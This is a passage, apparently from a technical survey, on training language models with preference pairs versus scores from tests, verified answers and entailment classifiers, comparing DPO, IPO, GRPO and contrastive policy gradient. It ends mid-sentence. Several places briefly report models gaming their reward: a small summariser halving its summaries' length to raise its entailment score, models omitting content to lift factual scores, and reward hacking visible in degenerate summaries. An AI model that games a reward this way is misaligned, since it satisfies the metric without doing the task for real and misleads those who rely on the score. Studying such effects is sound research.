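A ranking also doesn't record how good the two responses are in absolute terms. Suppose programs A and B pass 100% and 90% of the tests, each makes up 1% of what the reference policy writes, and the other 98% fails every test. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed and β = 0.5, the optimal policy writes A 6.6% of the time and B 5.4%, so both become more than five times as likely. If A and B instead pass 10% and 0% of the tests, and everything else passes all of them, the optimal policy makes both less than a fifth as likely as they were under the reference policy.

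The label and the score difference are the same in both cases, so DPO and IPO would initially raise the winner's probability and lower the loser's in each. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* argues that this makes sense only when one response is good and the other poor, and that a model should imitate both if both are good and forget both if both are poor. Matrenok and colleagues add that pushing two good responses in opposite directions creates conflicting updates. Pairs comparing these programs with the model's usual output could supply the missing information, but a dataset with one pair per prompt does not include them.

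### Ties and groups with equal scores

With a binary score, ranking a correct response above an incorrect one loses no information about the size of the difference, which is always 1. The reward optimum has a gap of 1/β between every correct response and every incorrect one. Running IPO at half the intended β gives it the same target gap, so IPO can optimise a binary reward if the dataset links enough correct and incorrect responses. DPO would still drive the probability of the incorrect responses towards zero.

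With binary scores, many responses tie. If a developer breaks a tie at random and records one label, DPO tries to separate two responses that should have a gap of zero. A soft label of 1/2 would give the right target, but developers often discard tied pairs instead.

Using a judge to break ties between equally scored responses introduces a different reward. For each of 50 reasoning problems, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi found two correct solutions, one in which the model backtracked to reconsider its work and one without backtracking. A test of the final answer would have scored both equally, but Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the solution without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Pairs labelled by this judge would train a model not to backtrack, even though backtracking may help it on harder problems.

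If the sampled responses to a prompt are all correct or all incorrect, they provide no pair to rank. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight of its attempts about two-thirds of the time. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) skipped such prompts when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, which removed roughly half of the mathematics samples in each batch.

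Like DPO, GRPO gets no signal when all the responses in a group have equal rewards, because subtracting the group's mean leaves zero for every response. Both methods lose the signal because they compare responses only with others in the same group. Using a pass rate as the reward can reduce this loss because it gives partial credit.

### How the choice of pairs changes the target

Developers also have to decide which of the sampled responses to pair. Lanchantin and colleagues paired the best response with the worst when the scores came from a reward model, and a random correct answer with a random incorrect one in mathematics. Matrenok and colleagues tried both the best against the worst of six and a ranking of two random samples. In the three-program example with β = 0.5, such rules lead to different policies even though the scores never change:

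| Rule | Pairs used | IPO: A, B, C | DPO: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | A–B, B–C, A–C | 56%, 29%, 15% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Best against worst | A–C | 51%, 31%, 19% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Passes all tests against does not | A–B, A–C | 58%, 21%, 21% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Scores differ by at least 0.2 | B–C, A–C | 42%, 42%, 16% | 50%, 50%, 0% |

These figures assume that each program has its own adjustable logit and that training starts from the reference policy. If we pair only the best program with the worst, B does not appear in the data, so its probability depends only on the starting point and the rescaling. If we instead pair programs that pass every test with programs that fail at least one, B counts as no better than C, as it would under a binary reward.

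A minimum margin uses some of the information in the scores by treating A and B as roughly equal. Halving β to 0.25 brings the IPO policy to 47%, 47% and 6%, close to the reward optimum of 51%, 42% and 7%. The cut-off is crude, though, because a difference of 0.2 counts as much as one of 0.9. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suggest a similar rule for human raters, who would declare a tie unless one response is significantly better, but warn that it works only where a coarse notion of success is enough.

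*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in 20–30% of pairs in popular preference datasets, a reward model did not score the preferred response higher than the rejected one. Some of these mismatches may be errors by the reward model rather than in the labels, but removing these pairs, along with pairs with close scores, consistently improved the trained models.

With more samples per prompt, the pairing rule also determines which responses training pushes hardest. In the first training step, DPO and IPO push each response up in proportion to its chance of being the winner minus its chance of being the loser. The table shows this difference for responses at various percentiles of the model's own scores, assuming no ties. The last two columns use groups of eight responses. Sun and colleagues used a rule like the one in the last column, pairing the highest-scoring response with a random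 one.

| Percentile of the response | Two random samples | Best against worst | Best against a random other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th | +0.98 | +0.93 | +0.92 |
| 90th | +0.80 | +0.48 | +0.40 |
| 75th | +0.50 | +0.13 | +0.01 |
| 50th | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 25th | −0.50 | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| 10th | −0.80 | −0.48 | −0.14 |

Pairing two random samples makes the training push rise steadily from the lowest-ranked response to the highest. Pairing the best with the worst concentrates training on the extremes, and pairing the best with a random response pushes all poor responses down about equally. In each case, the push on a response depends on its rank, not its score.

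How often each pair appears can also matter. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has only one adjustable parameter, so it cannot set each response's probability separately. When some pairs were compared more often than others, DPO reduced the best response's probability to 21%, and the average reward fell from 1 to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, the best response's probability reached 48% and the average reward rose to 1.17. IPO also lowered the average reward when the numbers of comparisons were uneven and raised it when they were equal.

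### Entailment scores

The same loss occurs with continuous scores, such as entailment probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives two summaries of one article entailment probabilities of 0.95 and 0.94, and gives two summaries of another article 0.95 and 0.05. Ranking produces the same label for both pairs, although the first difference is 0.01 and may be just classifier error, while the second is 0.9.

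With the logarithmic reward of Roit and colleagues, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two summaries by the ratio of their entailment probabilities, raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.5, this factor is 1.02 for the first pair and 361 for the second. If each article has only one pair, IPO's target factor is 2.7 for both pairs, and DPO's is infinite. Soft labels would distinguish the pairs, since σ(R − R′) is 0.503 for the first and 0.95 for the second.

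A minimum margin would drop the first pair, but the developer must decide whether to measure it in probabilities or in logarithms. Summaries with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by 0.01, but their log rewards differ by 0.69. The developer doesn't need to make this decision if the pairs are only ranked, because any increasing transformation of the scores leaves their order unchanged. This helps when the order of the scores is more trustworthy than their spacing, as it may be for a test suite in which a brute-force program passes most of the tests.

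## Results of preference training on tests, verified answers and entailment

A model trained on pairs made from scores may do worse than one trained on the scores themselves for two reasons. The pairs omit the size of each score difference, and in offline training the responses come from a model that the policy soon differs from. Mathematics and code help to separate these causes because most experiments there use a binary score, so every pair has the same score difference and no information about size is lost. Any shortfall in those experiments must come from the loss, the choice of pairs or the outdated responses.

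### Old and new data in mathematics and instruction following

Lanchantin and colleagues directly varied the age of the data. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used another to generate the responses. After every s updates, they copied the trained weights to the generating model, a step they call synchronisation. At s = 1, training is fully online because the current model generates every response. At s = ∞, the original model generates every response, as in ordinary offline DPO. They call the values in between semi-online. With batches of 64 problems, s = 100 means that the generating model answers 6,400 problems between synchronisations.

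The maths problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection, and a program compared each final answer with the known one. For instruction following, 1,000 prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model scored the responses. In both tasks, DPO received pairs of responses, while GRPO received the rewards themselves. The table gives percentages for accuracy on three maths tests and for scores on two instruction-following benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which GPT-4o judged.

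| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
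| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(Two tables in the paper label the instruction-following columns differently. The labels here follow the one that fits the reported error ranges.)

In mathematics, offline DPO achieved roughly half the improvement of the other methods. Refreshing the model that writes the training answers every 100 updates was enough to close the gap. The four better methods differ on Math500 by about as much as the reported errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points, which cover only the randomness in sampling answers, not the variation between training runs.

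The DPO runs differed in their reference policy as well as in the age of their data. The offline maths run kept its reference fixed, while the others updated it at each synchronisation. At s = 1 the reference is therefore always the current policy, so every pair keeps its starting weight of one half. Each update raises the log-probability of the correct answer and lowers that of the incorrect one with equal weight. GRPO does the same with a group of one correct and one incorrect answer, apart from a constant factor and a small KL penalty, so it is unsurprising that online DPO and GRPO scored alike. Because the reference moved with the policy, nothing in the online DPO loss pulled the policy back towards the original model.

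Keeping the reference model fixed made online maths training less stable. Early in training, short answers were more likely to be correct than long ones. Without reference updates, the model could collapse into writing ever shorter answers and earn lower validation rewards. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that the model's word choices became much less varied in every maths run except the offline one, and they could not reliably prevent this by rewarding variety.

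The instruction-following runs give a cleaner comparison, because all the DPO runs used a fixed reference and the same β. Offline DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 7.4 points and online DPO by 30.8. Both used the same loss and rule for choosing pairs, so most of the difference comes from the offline run's stale responses. The 1,500 updates covered the prompts about 48 times, and each time the offline run learned from the original model's answers.

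These runs also test whether the size of score differences matters, since the reward model's scores were graded. GRPO used the scores, while DPO used only the best and worst response in each group. Online DPO was ahead on AlpacaEval and GRPO on Arena-Hard. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, online DPO was ahead on both, by 83.1% to 75.2% on AlpacaEval and 60.1% to 55.0% on Arena-Hard. Ignoring the size of the differences did no visible harm. But the reward model tended to give long answers higher scores, and the theory predicts a loss in how close a policy comes to the KL-regularised optimum, which neither benchmark measures.

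Using more of the sampled responses made little difference. Lanchantin and colleagues tried pairing every correct maths answer with every incorrect one, and then also adding the GRPO loss. Neither change did noticeably better than using a single random pair. GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500 with groups of four answers, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve.

Semi-online training lets the generating model answer all the prompts for the next s updates in parallel, without waiting for new weights. This matters most for large models, which are slow to generate text. However, s = 100 was too unstable to use in the instruction-following task.

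### Program tests

An earlier comparison on code was much less favourable to DPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Code Llama models on APPS, a set of programming problems with tests. PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For what they call iterative DPO, they sampled five programs per problem, used the tests to label each correct or incorrect, and trained on the resulting pairs. If none of the five was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the winner.

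The table shows the percentage of introductory, interview-level and competition-level problems that each model solved within five attempts.

| Model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8 | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3 | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4 |
| 13 billion | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6 | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8 | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6 |
| 34 billion | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9 | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7 | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1 |

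Iterative DPO made the model worse at every size and level of difficulty. PPO helped the two larger models but not the smallest.

The results were more extreme on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and a problem counted as solved if one of ten selected programs passed the hidden tests. The supervised 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. Offline DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, reduced it to zero, and the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%.

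Ignoring how many tests a program passed cannot explain these failures, because the score was binary and PPO did not have that information either. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to responses missing from the data. They prove that every policy RLHF can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minima, including policies that favour responses no pair contains. The meaningless fragments fit this explanation. The small improvement from iterative DPO suggests that the source of the programs mattered, but it leaves most of the damage unexplained.

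The rule for hard problems may have contributed. When the winner came from the dataset and the loser from the model, the model could reduce the DPO loss by learning how the two sources differ instead of what makes a program correct. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems, but they also used a newer model and updated both the data and the reference policy more often, so their better results do not show which change matters most for code.

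The comparison also depends heavily on how well each method was tuned. In the same study, a basic version of PPO solved only 18.0% of introductory APPS problems with the largest model, well below both the supervised model and iterative DPO. Rescaling the advantages (how far each reward lies above or below the baseline) raised this to 38.1%, and a larger batch raised it to 42.3%. Letting the reference policy slowly follow the model during training brought it to the final 44.4%. The study did not make a comparable search for ways to improve DPO on code.

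The researchers' iterative procedure is also unlikely to have been faulty, because it worked on another task. When they trained a Llama 2 model to give safe answers using existing preference pairs, 71.8% of its answers were safe. After two rounds of training on new responses from the model, ranked by a learned reward model, 99.7% were safe, although the answers remained much less helpful than those from PPO.

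### Repeated rounds on verified answers

Iterative DPO with a modified loss has done better in mathematics. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems. The researchers formed up to ten pairs of solutions per problem, each with one correct and one incorrect final answer, and trained the model on them. The trained model then wrote the solutions for the next round and served as that round's reference policy.

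To the DPO loss they added the negative log-likelihood of the winner, divided by its length:

L = L_DPO − α · log π(y_w|x) / |y_w|

Here |y_w| is the number of tokens in the winner, and α is the weight of the new term, set to 1 in the experiments. The new term penalises any fall in the winner's probability, which the DPO loss alone allows.

| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
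| DPO, one round | 61.8% |
| Imitating the model's own correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO with the extra term, one round | 73.1% |
| DPO with the extra term, one round, twice as many pairs | 74.8% |
| DPO with the extra term, two rounds | 78.0% |
| DPO with the extra term, four rounds | 81.6% |

On the same pairs, the extra term added 11.3 points. Pang and colleagues found that the winners' log-probabilities fell during ordinary DPO and rose when they included the term. A second round added 3.2 points more than doubling the number of pairs from the original model did, which is a fair estimate of the gain from fresh data. The weakness of the DPO loss therefore lowered the score more here than the age of the data did.

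Training only on correct solutions was not enough either, because it also made incorrect ones more likely, and the two stayed close in probability. The losing solution in each pair was therefore useful. The gains shrank with each round, from 17.5 points in the first to 0.5 in the fourth, which Pang and colleagues see as a sign that reusing the same problems limits improvement. The method also raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH, a harder set of problems, and from 77.8% to 86.7% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge.

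Lanchantin and colleagues tried the same extra term in their online and semi-online maths runs and saw no benefit. They explain that the winners' log-probabilities did not fall much in those runs, so there was little to correct. Updating the data and the reference model frequently may prevent the fall that Pang and colleagues had to correct, but neither study tested this directly.

*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) later extended iterative training to mathematics and code problems with less reliable labels. The researchers split a large collection of maths problems into parts of about 160,000 prompts, because using them all in one round made it harder to keep the policy close to its data. For code, they mixed new problems with old ones in each round and collected new solutions. A variant called pDPO usually gave significantly better results than DPO, except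 on the code benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, possibly because those need little detailed reasoning.

*LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, lists several other studies from 2024 and 2025 that improved reasoning with repeated rounds of DPO. In methods of this kind, the preference data can come from a stronger teacher model as well as from an automatic check. But using a teacher brings back the problem from the APPS experiments if the winners come from one model and the losers from another.

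### Entailment and factual consistency

Summarisation differs from these tasks because its scores are graded and the scoring models are imperfect. Roit and colleagues used an entailment score directly as the reward for reinforcement learning. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. With a weak penalty for diverging from the original model, the share of summaries that the classifier labelled as entailed rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. With a stronger penalty, it reached 83.2%.

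The classifier that measured this improvement had also supplied the reward, so the figures overstate the real gain. Human raters were stricter, judging 27.3% of the original model's summaries to be fully supported by the article, compared with 56.6% after training with the weak penalty and 39.0% with the strong one. They also found the weakly penalised model's summaries more concise and better at covering the main points. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a person's job title, and the classifier had accepted most of the summaries with these errors as entailed.

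Using the same classifier to filter the training data was much less effective. A model fine-tuned only on summaries that the classifier accepted reached 74.5% on the automatic measure and 31.3% with human raters. This suggests that the classifier's scores helped more as a reward for reinforcement learning than as a filter for imitation, but Roit and colleagues did not test DPO on pairs built from those scores.

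Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) used DPO in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. The model produced two summaries of each article. Either both were the most likely results of a beam search, which keeps several candidate texts as it writes, or one was the top beam search result and the other was written by always taking the most likely next word. The researchers scored both summaries with two automatic measures of factual consistency and kept the pair only if the same summary scored higher on both. This removed between 27% and 37% of the pairs.

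The two measures have different scales, so adding their scores would require choosing weights. Converting the scores into pairs avoids this by comparing only rankings. On XSum, training raised the score on AlignScore, a third measure not used in the labelling, from 61.9 to 86.6 for the 406-million-parameter BART model. The score rose from 86.1 to 88.7 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 82.5 to 83.2 for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Ye and colleagues suggest that the reasoning model gained least because the measures were applied only to its final summary and missed errors in its reasoning.

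BART also improved more when trained on pairs with small differences than on pairs with large ones. Its AlignScore reached about 86 with either kind of similar pair, but only 72.0 when the researchers paired its best summary with a randomly sampled one, which was usually far less accurate. Pairs with a large difference in score are therefore not always useful, perhaps because the model can already tell such summaries apart. Requiring the measures to agree helped less consistently, raising AlignScore in 11 of 16 comparisons across the two datasets and lowering it in the other five.

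How the pairs were labelled made a large difference. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, used no scores and always labelled the beam-search summary the winner over a randomly sampled one. This worked when the two kinds of summary differed greatly in quality. But when Ye and colleagues applied the rule to a beam-search summary and a similar one, BART's AlignScore fell to 36.3, compared with 86.1 when they used the measures to choose the winner.

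Human preferences are also a poor substitute for a factual score. Choi and colleagues tested a 6-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. Its AlignScore was 89.2 after supervised fine-tuning, 88.1 after DPO on human preferences and 83.1 after PPO on the same kind of data. The raters judged overall quality, which includes much besides factual consistency.

The gains of Roit and colleagues are hard to compare with those of Ye and colleagues because their models and measures differ, and only Roit and colleagues used human raters. Ye and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their final experiments. In early tests it was very expensive, and models often lost the ability to summarise unless both the model and the scoring system were large. Roit and colleagues saw a related problem in their smallest model, which had 220 million parameters and learned to raise its entailment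 score by writing summaries half as long as the reference ones. DPO did not cause such a collapse in BART, which is not much larger. This may be because a model trained on a fixed set of pairs is never rewarded for finding new ways to exploit the score, which could offer some protection when the scoring system is weak.

Even so, models trained on factual pairs can also raise their factual scores by leaving things out. When ChatGPT judged overall quality on XSum, summaries from Ye and colleagues' Llama model won only 42.0% of comparisons with its summaries from before DPO, because ChatGPT preferred more detailed ones. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) reports the same effect in one of its two models. The method scores several long answers by their consistency and trains with DPO on the best and worst. On one benchmark, the factual score of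 a small Phi-3 model rose from 78.0 to 84.6, but the average number of claims in its answers fell from 90.2 to 70.7. A Llama 3 model's score rose from 79.8 to 82.1 while its answers made more claims.

A developer can also use a score to choose the best of several outputs, without further training. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) includes this as a baseline in a study of patient summaries. The researchers rank candidate summaries with a model that verifies claims and train with DPO on the resulting pairs. The baseline instead generates and checks eight summaries for every request and keeps the best, while the trained model writes only one.

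### Recipes that use both pairs and verifiable rewards

Developers can train a model with different methods for different kinds of reward. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tulu 3 models in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It kept this order for its Olmo 3 models in 2025. The DPO stage covers qualities that are hard to check automatically, and the last stage uses the results of automatic checks directly as numerical rewards, without turning them into pairs. DeepSeek instead trained its R1 model with GRPO on both verifiable and non-verifiable tasks.

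Lanchantin and colleagues tested how the order of such stages affects the result, using online DPO throughout. In the table, "Chat" means training on the ChatGPT prompts with the reward model. GPT-4o was again the judge for the last two columns.

| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
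| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat after maths left the model worse at maths than it was at the start. Training on chat first and then maths, the order used for Tulu 3, preserved most of the maths gains and also improved the chat scores. Mixing both kinds of prompt in each batch gave nearly the same maths accuracy as training on maths alone. However, the two sequential runs also differed in their settings. The run that ended with maths used a β of 0.1 and a moving reference in its second stage, while the run that ended with chat used a β of 0.01 and a fixed reference. The weaker penalty in the run that ended with chat may have caused the model to lose more of its maths ability.

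## Replacing the preference label with a score difference

The derivation of DPO passes through an equation that holds for any reward. For two responses to the same prompt, the optimal policy satisfies

R(x, y) − R(x, y′) = β · h*(y, y′)

DPO brings in preferences only after this point. A developer who already has scores knows the left side, and can train the policy to match it:

L(π) = E[ ( R(x, y) − R(x, y′) − β · h_π(y, y′) )² ]

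The loss still needs two responses per prompt, because the partition function cancels only when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. But it no longer needs a label saying which response won, because swapping the responses changes the sign of both terms inside the square and leaves the loss the same.

In the earlier pair, β·h was 0.3 and one program passed all ten tests. DPO gave the same loss whether the other program passed nine tests or none, but using the score difference gives different losses. If the other program passed none, the score difference is 1, the loss is 0.49 and the update increases h. If it passed nine, the score difference is 0.1, the loss is 0.04 and the update decreases h. Ties are usable too, since two programs with equal pass rates have a target of 0, which holds their odds at the reference value.

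Random errors in a checker's scores also leave the minimum of the squared loss unchanged if they average zero for every response, because the average target is still correct. Soft labels in DPO lack this property, because the average of σ over noisy differences is not σ of the average difference. Neither loss corrects systematic errors, such as always accepting a certain kind of wrong answer.

Some limits of preference pairs remain. The loss still does not distinguish a pair of good responses from a pair of bad ones with the same score difference, and both responses in a pair can still become less likely during training.

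### Contrastive policy gradient

This regression is the practical form of contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), which Flet-Berliac and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2024. They started from reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Leaving out the prompt, let u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and define the regularised reward

R_β(y) = R(y) − β · u(y)

The KL-regularised objective J is the average of R_β over responses from the policy. For a pair of responses, CoPG maximises

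ℓ(y, y′) = ( R_{β/2}(y) − R_{β/2}(y′) ) · u(y) + ( R_{β/2}(y′) − R_{β/2}(y) ) · u(y′)

The weight on each log-ratio is the amount by which that response's regularised reward exceeds the other's, with half the usual penalty.

A few lines of algebra lead from here to the squared error. Write Δ for R(y) − R(y′) and h for u(y) − u(y′). The first bracket is Δ − βh/2 and the second is its negative, so

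ℓ = (Δ − βh/2) · h = Δ·h − (β/2)·h²

Completing the square gives

ℓ = Δ²/(2β) − (Δ − β·h)²/(2β)

The first term does not depend on the policy. Maximising ℓ is therefore the same as minimising (Δ − β·h)².

The gradient shows why the loss uses β/2. Differentiating h² produces a factor of 2, which restores the full penalty:

∇ℓ = (Δ − β·h) · ( ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′) )

Every pair starts with a weight of one half in DPO, but with a weight equal to the score difference Δ in CoPG. In CoPG, pairing a program that passes every test with one that passes none therefore gives ten times the starting weight of pairing it with one that passes 90%. The weight shrinks as the gap approaches its target and changes sign if the gap overshoots.

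### One optimum for any source of data

Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that the expected value of the loss ℓ has a unique maximiser, which is π*, the policy that maximises J. Their theorem lets the two responses come from different distributions, μ1 and μ2, and assumes that μ1, μ2 and π_ref all give positive probability to the same responses.

The optimal policy π* makes every squared error zero, so no policy can do better. Any policy that does equally well must also have zero error on every pair that can occur, so R(y) − β·u(y) is the same for every response. The policy's probabilities are then proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β), and since they add up to one, the policy must be π*.

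The IPO proof requires both responses to come from the same μ, because a preference label is the wrong target for most pairs and the errors cancel only on average. A score difference is correct for every pair, so how often a pair appears changes its weight in training but not the location of the minimum. In the earlier example of three programs, A, B and C, comparing only A with B and A with C gives the same optimum as comparing every pair, whereas IPO gave a different policy for each choice of pairs.

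This invariance requires a policy flexible enough to fit all the targets at once. If it cannot, the frequent pairs determine where it compromises.

Scores make the targets more informative but do not fill gaps in the data, so the support condition is as strict as it was for IPO.

### Why the baseline removes the need for importance weights

Ordinary policy gradient methods subtract a baseline b from the reward to reduce noise. When the responses come from the current policy π, any b that does not depend on the response leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the average of ∇log π(y) under π is zero. When the responses come from another distribution μ, that average is generally not zero, so the choice of b changes the direction of the update.

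If both responses come from μ, the average CoPG gradient is

2 · E_{y∼μ}[ ( R_β(y) − b_μ ) · ∇log π(y) ], with b_μ = E_{y′∼μ}[ R_β(y′) ]

This looks like a policy gradient, except that both the responses and the baseline come from the dataset's distribution. If the two responses in a pair come from different distributions, each response's baseline is the average regularised reward under the other response's distribution.

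At the optimal policy, R_β(y) equals β·log Z for every response. Its average is also β·log Z under any distribution, so the bracket is zero for each response and the gradient is zero. Reweighting the responses would not change this, so CoPG needs no importance weights. It also doesn't require μ(y), so a developer can use responses written by people.

Without a baseline, the bracket would equal β·log Z at the optimum. Unless this is zero, the update would push each response's probability up or down according to how often the response appears in the data, moving the policy away from the optimum.

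### IPO and on-policy methods as special cases

Suppose every winner has a score of +1/4 and every loser a score of −1/4. The score difference is always 1/2, and the CoPG loss becomes

( 1/2 − β·h )² = β² · ( h − 1/(2β) )²

This is the IPO loss multiplied by a constant, so IPO is score regression with every score difference fixed at 1/2. For two programs with pass rates of 100% and 50%, IPO and CoPG have the same target at equal β. If the second program's pass rate is 90% instead, the IPO target is five times too large for optimising the pass rate. If it is 0%, the target is half as large as it should be.

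CoPG also includes ordinary policy gradients. When both responses come from the current policy, the baseline terms average to zero and the expected CoPG gradient is 2∇J(π). REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, has a leave-one-out version (RLOO) that generates k responses per prompt and uses the average regularised reward of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each. With k = 2, the baseline is the other response's regularised reward, and the RLOO gradient is identical to the CoPG gradient for that pair.

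The usual justification for RLOO requires fresh responses from the policy. The CoPG theorem shows that the two-sample update is also valid on a fixed dataset.

### A bandit with three known rewards

Flet-Berliac and colleagues first tested CoPG on the toy problem mentioned earlier, a bandit in which the policy chooses one of three arms and receives that arm's reward. The rewards were 2.5, 2 and 1, β was 0.5, and the reference policy was uniform. For each pair, they drew the first arm with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the second with 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. They trained CoPG on the rewards themselves and IPO on Bradley-Terry labels.

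This data was unhelpful because the worst arm made up 80% of the draws, and about 65% of the pairs contained the same arm twice and so provided no training signal. CoPG still reached the optimal policy, but IPO converged to a different one with some regret (the shortfall in J from the optimum).

The calculated optima show where that regret comes from:

| Policy | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
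| Reference policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.29 |
| Reward optimum, reached by CoPG | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 0 |
| IPO, β = 0.5, the experiment's sampling | 42.4% | 35.3% | 22.3% | 0.15 |
| IPO, β = 0.11, the experiment's sampling | 67.3% | 29.1% | 3.6% | 0.001 |
| IPO, β = 0.11, uniform sampling | 70.6% | 25.9% | 3.5% | under 0.001 |

The IPO proof assumes that both arms in a pair come from the same distribution, but here they came from different ones. This hardly matters here, because the policy at the IPO minimum is within about 0.1 percentage points of the one that maximises win probability under the second distribution. Almost all of the regret comes from using the same β for two rewards on different scales. With uniform sampling, lowering β to 0.11 brings IPO almost exactly to the reward optimum.

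The bandit is a mild case because its labels are random draws that reflect the size of each reward difference. With ranked labels and uniform sampling, no β could reproduce the correct spacing, as in the three-program example.

The experiment also tested naive policy gradients on the same data. Without a baseline, they made the policy worse than it was at the start. All the rewards are positive, so every arm in the data was pushed up, and the worst arm was pushed up most because it appeared most often.

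A baseline equal to the policy's average reward helped, but training still converged to a biased solution. The paper defines this baseline without the KL penalty. At the optimum, the baseline is 2.32 but the regularised reward of every arm is 2.13, so the gradient does not vanish there. Including the penalty would bring the baseline to 2.13 as well. The result therefore shows that the tested baseline leads to a biased solution, but not that the CoPG baseline is the only one with the right stationary point. The CoPG baseline does have a practical advantage because it needs only the dataset, not samples from the current policy or a network to estimate their value.

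### Tests on summaries and dialogues

The larger experiment in the CoPG paper used TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries. Flet-Berliac and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on human-written summaries and treated the Cohere reward model described earlier as the true reward. CoPG used the reward model's scores for both summaries in each pair, while DPO and IPO used only a label showing which summary scored higher. Every method trained for two epochs on the same fixed pairs.

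For each method, they tried six values of β and chose the one with the highest final reward: 0.06 for CoPG, 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO. In new runs at these values, scored on 1,024 validation prompts, CoPG had the highest reward throughout and improved fastest. IPO came second and DPO third.

Tuning β separately for each method avoids the main weakness of the bandit comparison. With each method at its best β, IPO had a target gap of 50 for every pair, while CoPG's target gap was about 17 for each point of difference in reward. The two targets matched only for pairs whose rewards differed by 3 points.

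Targets this large are hard to fit, which may help explain why CoPG became unstable at the lowest β. Its reward collapsed there, but its validation loss did not indicate a problem, so a developer has to generate and score new text to monitor training, even though the training itself uses none. IPO's reward had no such drop over the range tested.

These results measure success at raising a particular reward, not summary quality. The researchers noticed signs of reward hacking after two epochs, and one of DPO's late summaries ended in a long run of question and exclamation marks.

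A second experiment compared reward with KL divergence on Anthropic's dialogues. CoPG reached higher rewards at lower divergence than either DPO or IPO, and DPO tended to move furthest from the reference policy. This comparison is closer to what the theory predicts, because J includes the KL penalty as well as the reward. But each method ran only at the β that had given it the highest reward, so the experiment does not show the full range of trade-offs between reward and divergence.

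Both experiments used a reward learned from preferences. The researchers suspected that CoPG's advantage would be larger for other rewards, but they did not experiment with unit tests or entailment scores, the two examples they used to motivate the method.

### REBEL and repeated regression

Gao, Chang and colleagues derived nearly the same loss in *REBEL* (April 2024). They wanted a simpler replacement for PPO, which can require four large models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the network that estimates the baseline.

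REBEL trains in rounds. In round t, the current policy π_t generates one response to each prompt, and a second response comes either from π_t or from an existing dataset. Training then minimises

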